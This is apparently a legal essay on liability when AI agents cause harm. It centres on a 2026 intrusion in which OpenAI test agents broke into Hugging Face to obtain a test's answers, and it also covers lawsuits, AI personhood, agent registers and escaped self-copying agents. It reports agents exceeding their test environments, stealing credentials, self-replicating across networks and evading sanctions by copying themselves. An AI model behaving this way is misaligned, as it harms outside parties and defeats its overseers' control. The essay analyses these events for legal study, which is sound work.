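Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for now, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Suppose the company changed its mind and sued OpenAI for its losses from the intrusion.

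### The developer's own carelessness

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty to take reasonable care, that OpenAI failed to take that care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss for which courts award damages. The court would look at what people did when they built the test network, switched off the filters and responded to the alerts, so it would not need to decide whether the agents' acts were anyone's conduct.

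There is plenty of evidence about how OpenAI's staff acted. They took a compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed the hacking tests two days later. In a letter from several states on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

OpenAI could be liable even if nobody expected an attack on Hugging Face. As Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not the precise way it came about. One case they cite is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and an eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole. The vapour exploded, which no one could have predicted. The House of Lords still allowed the boy's claim, because burns were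 a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them.

Blycha and colleagues conclude that a company cannot use an agent's unpredictability to deny that harm was foreseeable, because the unpredictability is part of the risk. This reverses Matthias's argument that people who cannot predict a learning machine lack the control that blame requires. In negligence, people who know they cannot predict a machine have a reason to take more care with it or leave it switched off.

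Soon after the first disclosures, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of legal precedent but that later defendants could not. OpenAI's later timeline showed that agents had reached the internet as early as May, which makes it harder for the company to say it was surprised by what happened in July.

OpenAI also answers that every major AI laboratory faces this problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable but does not decide the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a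 sensible precaution.

Hugging Face might have more trouble with the type of loss, because American courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs someone money without injuring anyone or damaging property. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, local businesses sued for the trade they lost when residents moved out. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California rejected their negligence claims because the losses were purely economic. If Hugging Face had mainly lost staff time, OpenAI would rely on that decision, and Hugging Face would have to argue that tampering with its servers damaged its property. The family of a patient who died after an agent deleted a hospital's records would not have this problem.

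If two firms ran a test together, as Anthropic and Irregular did, a court could also find both careless and divide the damages between them. Courts do this routinely, but they would need to know which firm should have noticed the open connection.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

According to eNCA, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote that OpenAI would have been responsible for the break-in if one of its employees had carried it out, but that the law does not yet treat an AI agent's break-in the same way.

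Weil is referring to vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for a wrong that a worker commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised the worker carefully. Under that rule, Hugging Face would not need to identify a careless manager or explain what OpenAI should have done with the alerts.

Employers are not liable for everything their workers do. A senior auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues on the internet. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a vendetta against the company and not doing his job. OpenAI's agents look more like workers who do their job by forbidden means. They broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. If human employees had done the same, OpenAI would probably have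 been liable.

But a claim over the agents fails before a court gets that far. An employer is vicariously liable only if the worker committed a wrong for which the victim could have sued the worker. Under current law, an AI system owes nobody a duty of care and has no duty to stay out of other people's computers, so the agents committed no wrong for which OpenAI could be vicariously liable. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, also doubts that courts are ready to extend vicarious liability to the acts of something that is not human.

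English judges once had another theory, which would suit AI systems better. The law attributes the worker's acts to the employer, who is liable if doing them would have been a wrong on the employer's part, whatever the worker's own legal position. Lord Denning favoured this view in the 1950s, but the House of Lords rejected it in 1956, in *Staveley Iron and Chemical v Jones*. A court that revived it could ask whether OpenAI would have wronged Hugging Face by doing what the agents did. That would be the agent view in private law, and a judge would have to decide that software can perform acts in the required sense.

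Even then, the result might reward the wrong behaviour. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns against applying agency law naïvely to AI systems, and quotes an earlier article by Matthew Oliver to explain why. A principal's liability depends on how much the principal controls the agent, so a more autonomous agent makes liability less likely, and operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

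A shop generally answers for the careless driving of its own delivery staff, but not for that of an outside courier, because it does not control how the courier works. This is the familiar distinction between an employee and an independent contractor. Under the same rule, a developer that removed its own ability to override a system would make the system look more like the courier, and would therefore pay less in damages for a more dangerous design. States could avoid responsibility in the same way under the control test in Article 8 of the ILC Articles.

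Kolt does not propose applying agency law directly to software, but draws on it mainly for ideas. He would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He also recommends a counterpart to another American rule, which makes principals liable for their own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". This rule avoids the perverse incentive to give up control, because doing so can itself be negligent. It also does not require the AI to be a wrongdoer in law, because it rests on the developer's own negligence. But the claimant must then prove that negligence, which vicarious liability would not have required.

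Kolt doubts that this rule should keep its usual limit to foreseeable harm when AI agents are so unpredictable. His doubt is justified if courts ask whether anyone foresaw the particular act. The limit should cause claimants less trouble if courts ask about the kind of harm, as in the Edinburgh manhole case.

### Selling a defective product

Product liability depends more on the condition of the product than on the care taken in making it. In American law, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or a missing warning. The defendant must be in the business of supplying such products, and the conduct that makes it liable is supplying the defective one.

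Claimants are already suing over chatbots. Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports a suit filed in April 2026 that alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn. A month later Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued over psychological harm he attributes to ChatGPT. His six claims include product liability, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*.

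Both suits concern a product that OpenAI had put on the market, but the more capable of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. If an experimental car leaves its maker's test track and hits a house, the homeowner has a good claim for careless testing, but the maker has not sold anyone a defective car.

This route suits a different case, where a customer is running the system. Kimi K3, the model that got around the limits of its test environment, is publicly available. If a small firm ran it and it broke into a neighbour's servers, the neighbour might prefer to sue Moonshot as the manufacturer. American courts allow bystanders to bring such claims. But the neighbour would usually have to show that a safer design was practicable, which is much like showing negligence. Moonshot could also argue that the firm had altered the model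 after downloading it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer of Matthias's self-adjusting lift could therefore no longer escape liability just because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. But the directive compensates only human beings, for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work, so neither Hugging Face nor the firm whose executive was stuck on the 34th floor would get anything under it.

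### Weil's strict liability

Some activities make people liable for harm however careful they are. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had hired competent contractors and had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought something onto his land likely to do damage if it escaped. In modern American law, the standard examples of such activities are blasting and storing explosives. A related rule covers people who keep wild animals.

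In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would then pay for the harm its systems did even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The relevant conduct would be the decision to build or run the system, which someone always makes. A claimant would not have to prove that the AI was a wrongdoer, that the product was defective or that an engineer should have noticed an alert.

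Under the standard American definition, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not a matter of common usage. The second condition might be met, since few companies run hacking tests with the filters off, although ordinary use of chatbots is common. The first is harder to meet. Copying files is not physical harm, and the incidents of 2026 are poor evidence of what happens when everyone is careful, because they involved misconfigured connections and neglected alerts that reasonable care might have prevented. A court could decide that ordinary negligence law is enough.

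Weil's proposal is more persuasive for harms that no defendant could pay for. A developer that risks causing a catastrophe larger than its own assets will not fully take that risk into account, because it cannot lose more than it has. Weil would therefore let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the larger danger. Suppose that a test carries a one in 100 chance of a break-in costing $1 million, and a one in a million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 million per test. If courts can collect only after a break-in, which happens in one test out of 100, they must add $100 million to each award to make the developer bear the full cost of its risk.

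Estimates like the one-in-a-million figure would be very hard to prove, and an award 100 times larger than the victim's loss would face constitutional objections in the United States. Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in an amended registration statement on 10 November that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. That supports Weil's diagnosis, but it also means compulsory insurance would leave the largest risks uncovered.

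Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for those who deploy AI agents an open legal question. They fear that it will deter companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage the liability or insure against it. Weil could reply that if a company can't insure an activity at any price, that is a reason to doubt it should carry on the activity.

### When the claim depends on what someone knew

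Knowledge still matters in some civil cases, and courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal. The leading decision is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had set for such failures, and sold ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

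Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which required it to show that B2C2 had known of the buyers' error. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, above all when he wrote the code. It asked whether he had chosen the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it and intending to profit from that. He had not, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them.

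The majority's method suited B2C2's program because the program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same result. The programmer had written the figure of 10 himself, and a judge could ask him why. Nobody wrote a line telling OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. Their developers set up training that rewarded persistence on hard tasks, and the resulting habits were spread across a vast number of learned numerical values. If a judge asked the developers what they were thinking when they made the model, their answers would concern test scores and not Hugging Face.

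A court could sensibly adapt the method by asking what people knew about a model's tendencies when they started a run, and OpenAI's alerts in June and July would help to answer that. Usually, people will have known of a risk but not what the model was about to do, which may prove negligence or recklessness but not knowledge. Applied to learned systems, the majority's approach would therefore tend to defeat any claim that requires knowledge, unless the claimant can show that someone planned the result.

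Lord Mance's approach works better because it does not depend on how the software reached its decision. It works for a contract that a court can undo after a person has looked at it, but not for a theft of data, which is complete before anyone looks.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) and made the airline pay.

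California has since legislated against the same argument. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and can still blame other people or companies. The statute creates no new claim, so a claimant must still prove negligence or some other wrong. If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents had acted on their own, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to.

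Federal law offers Hugging Face little more, because a civil suit under the CFAA requires the same intentional break-in as a prosecution. The bill from Hawley and Murphy would change this by applying its "should have known" standard for developers to civil claims too.

### The suits against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the group filed in San Francisco Superior Court and alleges that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

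LASST was not a victim of the break-in, but it is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices that have cost them money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It relies on California's computer-access statute to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful.

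Because that statute requires knowledge, LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The allegation about the agents is legally novel, since it treats what software registered as something the company knew. The majority in *Quoine* looked to a human being's knowledge instead. The allegation about employees is more conventional but harder to prove. Wilful blindness generally means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation, whereas OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts and drew the wrong conclusions.

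LASST's general position is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". This goes well beyond Assembly Bill 316, which removes an excuse but does not attribute the agents' conduct to the company. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that the aim is to ensure the law can connect such harms to a responsible person or company.

California's case against OpenAI needs no new theory of attribution because it concerns the company's own conduct. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous,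 missed or ignored the signs that agents had got out, and misled the public about its precautions.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the figure is right, it will help anyone who later has to prove that OpenAI could have foreseen a break-in. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI".

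Four days earlier, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes their aim as halting further development. The groups cite several more incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and an intrusion into an Australian government health database. A court is less likely to order a halt to development than to tell one company to fix its test network, but the list of incidents makes it harder for any of the five developers to call the dangers unforeseeable.

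Anthropic has warned in a securities filing that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

None of the three suits would compensate Hugging Face. The two advocacy suits ask for court orders, and the Unfair Competition Law does not let private claimants recover damages. California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued, along with any profits from the violations. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by each entity, the penalties for the attack would come to $3.5 million. The total could be far higher if the court also counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled about its safety practices.

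## Could the AI system be the one that acts in law?

Hugging Face would struggle to hold OpenAI liable for the break-in the way an employer is liable for its staff's wrongs, because software has no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong. Legislators could change that by giving AI systems their own legal status, as the new-category view proposes. A court could then find that the agents themselves had broken in.

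The boldest proposals would make an AI system a legal person, with rights as well as duties. More cautious ones would give it duties but no rights. Others would leave its legal status unchanged and treat it as if it had intentions, solely to work out which people were at fault.

### Electronic persons

A legal person need not be human or conscious. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. The American law professor Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI system could qualify. One of his test cases was an AI trustee, which would manage money for someone else's benefit. It could not repay what it lost through mismanagement, but Solum answered that it could carry insurance. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes his general point that asking whether something is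 a legal person means asking which rights and duties it can and should have. These can differ from one kind of legal person to another.

The idea reached politics in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. According to Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026), an EU advisory committee called the status inappropriate that year, an expert group advised against it in 2019, and the Commission rejected it. The Parliament had dropped the idea by October 2020, when it passed a resolution on liability stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

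Alicia Lai proposed in 2021 that the law treat an advanced AI system like a limited company. The system would be the defendant and would have to carry insurance, while its creators would pay only for egregious conduct. Under that scheme, Hugging Face could claim on the agents' policy without proving that anyone at OpenAI was careless. It would probably do better than under present law if its loss was small, but it might do worse if the loss exceeded the policy limit, because OpenAI would no longer be liable for the rest if it had only been ordinarily careless.

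### The objections to personhood

Critics' main fear is that makers would use an electronic person to shield themselves from liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that such a person would be a "legal black hole" that absorbs human responsibility, and that no court could truly punish it.

Whether that happens depends on which existing kind of legal person the new one resembles. Employees and subsidiary companies are both legal persons, but an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, while a parent company generally does not pay for its subsidiary's wrongs. If the law modelled AI persons on employees, OpenAI's exposure to liability would grow, because its agents could then commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires. Lai's scheme is closer to the subsidiary model. Courts sometimes disregard a company's separate legal status and make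 its owners pay, and Robert Thompson found in a 1991 study that they did so in about 40% of the cases he covered involving closely held companies. But a victim who has to ask a court to do that must again argue about what the humans did.

An electronic person also needs money. Roman law met this need with the *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage in business. Creditors could claim up to the value of the fund, or the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a digital version, in which registered capital or insurance must back an AI agent. That could work for a system that a company launches openly, but somebody has to provide the money first.

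Punishment is another difficulty, because a court cannot jail software and a fine may not affect its behaviour. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reply that besides deterring, sanctions can take a faulty system out of operation or correct it, even if the system fears nothing. On deterrence, they cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's game-theoretic argument for giving AI systems property rights so that they have something to lose. This works only for systems whose behaviour changes when their property is at risk. Leibo and colleagues also concede that an agent could escape a sanction by copying itself and getting new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business may start a "phoenix" company to leave its debts behind.

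The law regulates companies by regulating the people through whom they act, as O'Keefe and colleagues note. This weakens the comparison that supporters of personhood often draw between AI systems and companies, which also have no bodies or minds. A British company, for example, must have at least one human director. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2015 that a founder could get round such limits in the United States by setting up a limited liability company, binding it to follow an algorithm's decisions and then resigning. Under many state statutes, such a company dissolves by default after 90 days without members, and lawyers disagree about whether the founder can contract out of that rule. Either way, the plan starts with a human founder, whom a claimant could look for.

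### States that have ruled it out

Some American states have legislated against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and Mukherjee and Chang cited both statutes as current law in March 2026. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further, proposing to declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property or running companies, and hold their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause.

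These statutes are an obstacle to a scheme like Lai's. They may not prevent a state from giving AI systems duties without rights, because a legal person is usually defined as having both. But a judge might decide that anything a court can find in breach of the law is effectively a legal person.

### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, is mainly about a different danger, that an AI agent will do whatever its user or employer wants, even if it is illegal. They worry most about governments, which could use obedient software to replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. They propose designing agents that refuse to break the law.

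*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) argues that the law imposes duties on persons, so at present it makes no more sense to say that an AI should follow the law than to say that a cow should. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose making AI agents "legal actors". The law would have to recognise that an agent can take actions of its own, which a court can attribute to it, and impose duties on it. It would not have to give the agent any rights.

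O'Keefe and colleagues argue that legal rights and duties don't have to go together. The law protects young children and people in comas while expecting much less of them than of most adults, so it could also impose duties on an entity that it does not protect. The main historical precedent is slave codes, which imposed duties on people to whom they gave no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues mention these codes only to reject them as a model. They also admit that once AI agents matter economically, there may be strong pressure to give them rights too.

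O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a tool could have duties, which anyone who holds the instrument view will deny. After a stabbing we blame the person who used the knife, but they say that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They think AI agents are becoming like that knife, because they can reason about legal rules and adjust what they do.

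Most of the enforcement would be against people. A legislature might require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, make anyone who deploys a lawless agent strictly liable, or forbid people to knowingly possess one. For government work, O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to pass a test of lawfulness before deployment. They doubt that lawsuits afterwards would be enough, since violations may be hard to detect, causation hard to prove, companies unable to pay and officials immune. Under this scheme the agent's duties become a standard for judging its makers, whereas critics of personhood worry that makers would use the machine to avoid liability.

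The scheme would also help Hugging Face. If a statute required agents to stay out of other people's computers, OpenAI's agents would have committed a wrong by breaking in. O'Keefe notes that this would supply the underlying wrong that vicarious liability now lacks. Hugging Face would still have to persuade a court to treat the agents like employees.

A legislature could get the same result more simply by making a company directly liable when an AI system does something that would be a crime or civil wrong if a person did it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a founder who hands a company over to AI agents that no human oversees. The agents can do such things whatever their legal status. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to outsiders if the same conduct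 by an adult of sound mind would have been negligent or an intentional wrong.

O'Keefe calls this the "fictive" approach and prefers real duties. Juries may struggle to imagine a human doing what AI agents do, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memories or dealing with hundreds of people at once. A law written only for AI would also have no human equivalent to compare it with. These are reasonable worries about future systems, but the intrusion at Hugging Face involved stealing credentials and copying private data, which human hackers do all the time. In cases like that, the Rhode Island formula would apply to the developer without giving the software any legal status.

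### Whether software can have a guilty mind

Many legal duties involve a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. If AI systems cannot have mental states, they cannot breach those duties.

O'Keefe and colleagues give two answers. First, many legally relevant mental states may be functional. To intend something is, at least in large part, to have a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it. Developers try to train such dispositions into their models, and a system could have an intention in this sense without any inner experience. Second, the aim of the law here is to protect people, so lawyers can ask which way of attributing mental states to AI works best and set aside the metaphysics.

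On the functional view, a court could find that Claude Opus 4.7 broke in knowingly in Anthropic's test runs, at least in those where the model did not decide that the real company was part of the exercise. The research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which suggests that such systems can change course for the kind of reason that matters in law.

This falls well short of moral agency in the usual sense, which involves deserving blame. Leibo and colleagues think lawyers can do without it. They imagine an AI model of a dead person serving as executor of that person's will. It would need to be faithful, consistent and hard to manipulate, and none of that depends on whether it is conscious. That seems right for managing an estate, but it's less convincing for criminal law, where a conviction expresses blame as well as serving a purpose, and would express very little if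 nobody deserved it.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from causation. Writing in August 2026, after the first disclosures, he argued that an agent that makes its own decisions is responsible for them, and that the law could extend responsibility to AI agents where tracing a decision to a human has become impractical. He imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual. But he also says that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible, and he leaves each society to decide what justice would mean for a machine. Until a society decides that, declaring the agent responsible may only record that investigators gave up on finding a responsible person.

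An AI system's disposition to follow the law also has to last. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, warns that it may reward systems for appearing to follow the law rather than for being disposed to follow it. A developer may be unable to tell the two apart until the system is somewhere the developer cannot watch it. A system that breaks into other people's machines to copy itself there has already failed to follow the law, so its legal duties would be least useful in the cases where nobody can enforce them.

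### Arresting the software

Leibo and colleagues deal more directly with systems that no one operates. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, but the agent keeps running and causes harm years later.

One response is to require every AI agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Some writers think this would fail if the sponsor died or hid behind shell companies, or if the system "escaped", meaning that it acted beyond its owner's control. They would therefore give such a system a default legal status. They treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that lawmakers can grant or impose separately, so an ownerless agent might be open to lawsuits and sanctions without having a vote or a right to continued existence.

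Their model is the law of the sea. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so in many countries a claimant can bring an action *in rem*, against the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if no owner comes forward to settle the claim, sell it to pay the judgment. Applied to AI, Leibo and colleagues would let a court:

- seize the money the system uses to operate
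- order the "arrest" of its core software
- revoke its registration, if it has one, and with it the right to do business

If the system lost its registration, other agents would refuse to deal with it, and companies that supply large AI models could cut off its access. This would hinder an agent that relies on a provider's model much more than one that runs its own copy.

The comparison with ships has two weaknesses. Software can be in many places at once, so a court that seizes one copy leaves the others running, whereas a ship is a single object that has to enter a harbour eventually. A ship is also worth money, while a seized copy of software may be worth nothing at auction.

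The other weakness is that a court can seize a thing without making it a person. The United States government has long brought forfeiture cases against property by name, including one in the 1820s against 422 casks of wine, without anyone thinking that the wine itself had broken the law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that such actions concern people's rights in the thing. If an ownerless agent had a bank balance, a legislature could let its victims claim against the balance in the same way. Personhood might make the procedure tidier, for instance by letting a court appoint a guardian to speak for the agent, but victims would be paid from the agent's account either way.

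### Using the machine as evidence about people

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the real issue is keeping the companies behind AI agents responsible for their products. Mukherjee and Chang share that aim. They think a corporation-like status for AI would create an "opaque" fiction that hides the humans, so they propose a different fiction, "operational agency", which is meant to keep those humans visible. A court would examine three features of the system as if it were an agent and use each as evidence about the people who built, adapted or used it.

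The system's goals take the place of intent. A court would look at what the developers rewarded in training, what data they used to adjust the model and what they set it to maximise. Rewarding a system for getting round copyright protections is evidence that they wanted infringement. A vaguer goal, such as keeping users engaged whatever the consequences, might show recklessness or negligence.

Many AI systems produce risk scores and warnings as they run. Mukherjee and Chang argue that these predictions stand in for foresight, so a developer cannot call an outcome unforeseeable if its own system predicted it, just as a drug company cannot say that of a side effect that appeared in its own trials.

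On this approach, the AI system's safeguards count as its care, and the test for carelessness is a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that watching a test overnight costs $20,000 and would remove a 5% chance of a $1 million loss. Leaving the test unwatched is careless because the expected loss of $50,000 is greater than the cost of watching it. The system's own risk estimates can help a court estimate P.

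Mukherjee and Chang divide responsibility by drawing a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, with weighted links showing how much each contributed. Most of the responsibility falls on the user if the user tricks a well-guarded system into doing harm, but on the developer if an innocent request sets off a failure that the developer knew about.

The method would suit a claim against OpenAI quite well, because the published accounts describe the prototype's training, the reduced safeguards and the early alerts. A court could already consider these facts in an ordinary negligence case, so the method would mostly help to organize them.

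The argument is weakest where it moves from the system's goals to its makers' intent. Mukherjee and Chang describe those goals as the encoded will of the system's creators, but OpenAI rewarded persistence, and its staff did not choose the break-in that resulted. They accept that some emergent behaviour may be hard to attribute to any design choice. Arguments from foresight have a similar limit. Claude's remarks about real targets help to prove that someone should have been watching, but Anthropic's staff read them only afterwards, so they do not prove the knowledge that a hacking charge requires.

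### Registering every agent

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha and colleagues, proposes a register of every AI agent that does anything of consequence, to record in advance who answers for it. Each agent would be a registered legal object, like a ship or a plot of land, rather than a legal person. It would be tied to an identified person or company and to documents setting out what it may do.

Software attached to the agent would check each significant act against those documents beforehand, then allow it, block it or refer it to a human. When the agent dealt with another organisation, it would have to present a credential that the organisation could verify. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority, which would also cancel every credential derived from it, including those of registered copies.

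Others have proposed registers with different incentives. Kevin Werbach's has three tiers. The lowest gives an agent an identifier, and the highest requires a bond to cover claims. The EU already requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register them, but Blycha and colleagues think most AI agents probably fall outside that rule.

Under the scheme proposed by Blycha and colleagues, an agent set up to act on its own behalf could not register, because the register does not permit unclear ownership. An agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired or when it failed to check in on time, and registered businesses would then refuse to deal with it. The proposal leaves open whether the law should instead recognise such an agent as a person.

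How much this achieves depends on how many organisations join. A supercomputing centre is simulating the harm that agents do with and without the scheme, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet reported the results. They want registration to start early because unregistered copies may soon spread easily. They cite an Anthropic experiment from October 2026 in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivial to break into. Each generation of copies left notes for the next, and later generations got better at setting themselves up on new hardware.

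### A system with no name and no money

Suppose a copy like those is running on hijacked home computers in several countries. It has never registered and has no known property, and it wipes a hospital's records.

If a statute made every AI system a legal person, the hospital could sue the copy, but it would have nowhere to deliver the papers and nothing to collect if it won by default. Compulsory insurance would not help, because nobody would have bought a policy for an unintended copy. If the law gave the copy duties without rights, a judge could declare that it had breached them, but that finding would help the hospital only if the law still linked the copy to a person or company that could pay.

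Police might find and seize some of the hijacked computers. But their owners did nothing wrong, so a court could not fairly sell the computers to compensate the hospital. The software would not need to be a legal person for the police to remove it.

Registration might have more effect, though only indirectly. Blycha and colleagues expect it to cut a copy off from anything it has to get by dealing with others, but not to stop the copy from taking over a device, which they regard as a network security problem. Fewer and fewer businesses would be willing to deal with a copy that rents servers or sells its work, but registration would not affect a copy that runs entirely on stolen computing power.

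Operational agency depends on records. If investigators could trace the copy to a developer, the training goals, test results and safety choices in that developer's files would still be evidence of how careful its staff had been. If the copy had changed a great deal since those files were written, they would be weaker evidence of why it attacked a hospital. If nobody could tell where the copy came from, investigators would not know whose files to request.

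In medieval Europe, a court could outlaw a person, withdrawing the law's protection so that anyone could punish them without breaking the law. Outlawing such a copy would not require it to have an address or a bank account, but software has no legal protection to withdraw. A security firm that wiped the copy from a stranger's computer would have to worry about the rights of the computer's owner, which outlawing the copy would not affect.

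## Does escape end the link to the people who made or ran the system?

If an escaped copy of an AI system wiped a hospital's records, the hospital could recover nothing from the copy, so its lawyers would look for the people who made or ran the original. The best arguments for holding those people responsible start from a human decision to use the system. Gaeta relies on the soldier's decision to launch the weapon, and Pacholska on the commander's decision to authorise its deployment. But when a system escapes from a test, nobody has decided to send it out, and its operators wanted it to stay where it was.

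None of the models in the 2026 incidents escaped in this sense, so there is no precedent. Lawyers would have to argue from older cases about tests, prisoners, animals, satellites and computer worms.

### Whether running a test is a deployment

Engineers decided to run the model, chose its task and gave it tools. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists "internal deployment" as a stage in a model's life cycle, alongside training and release. If starting a model inside a laboratory is a deployment, Gaeta's reasoning seems to cover a government's tests as well as its attacks.

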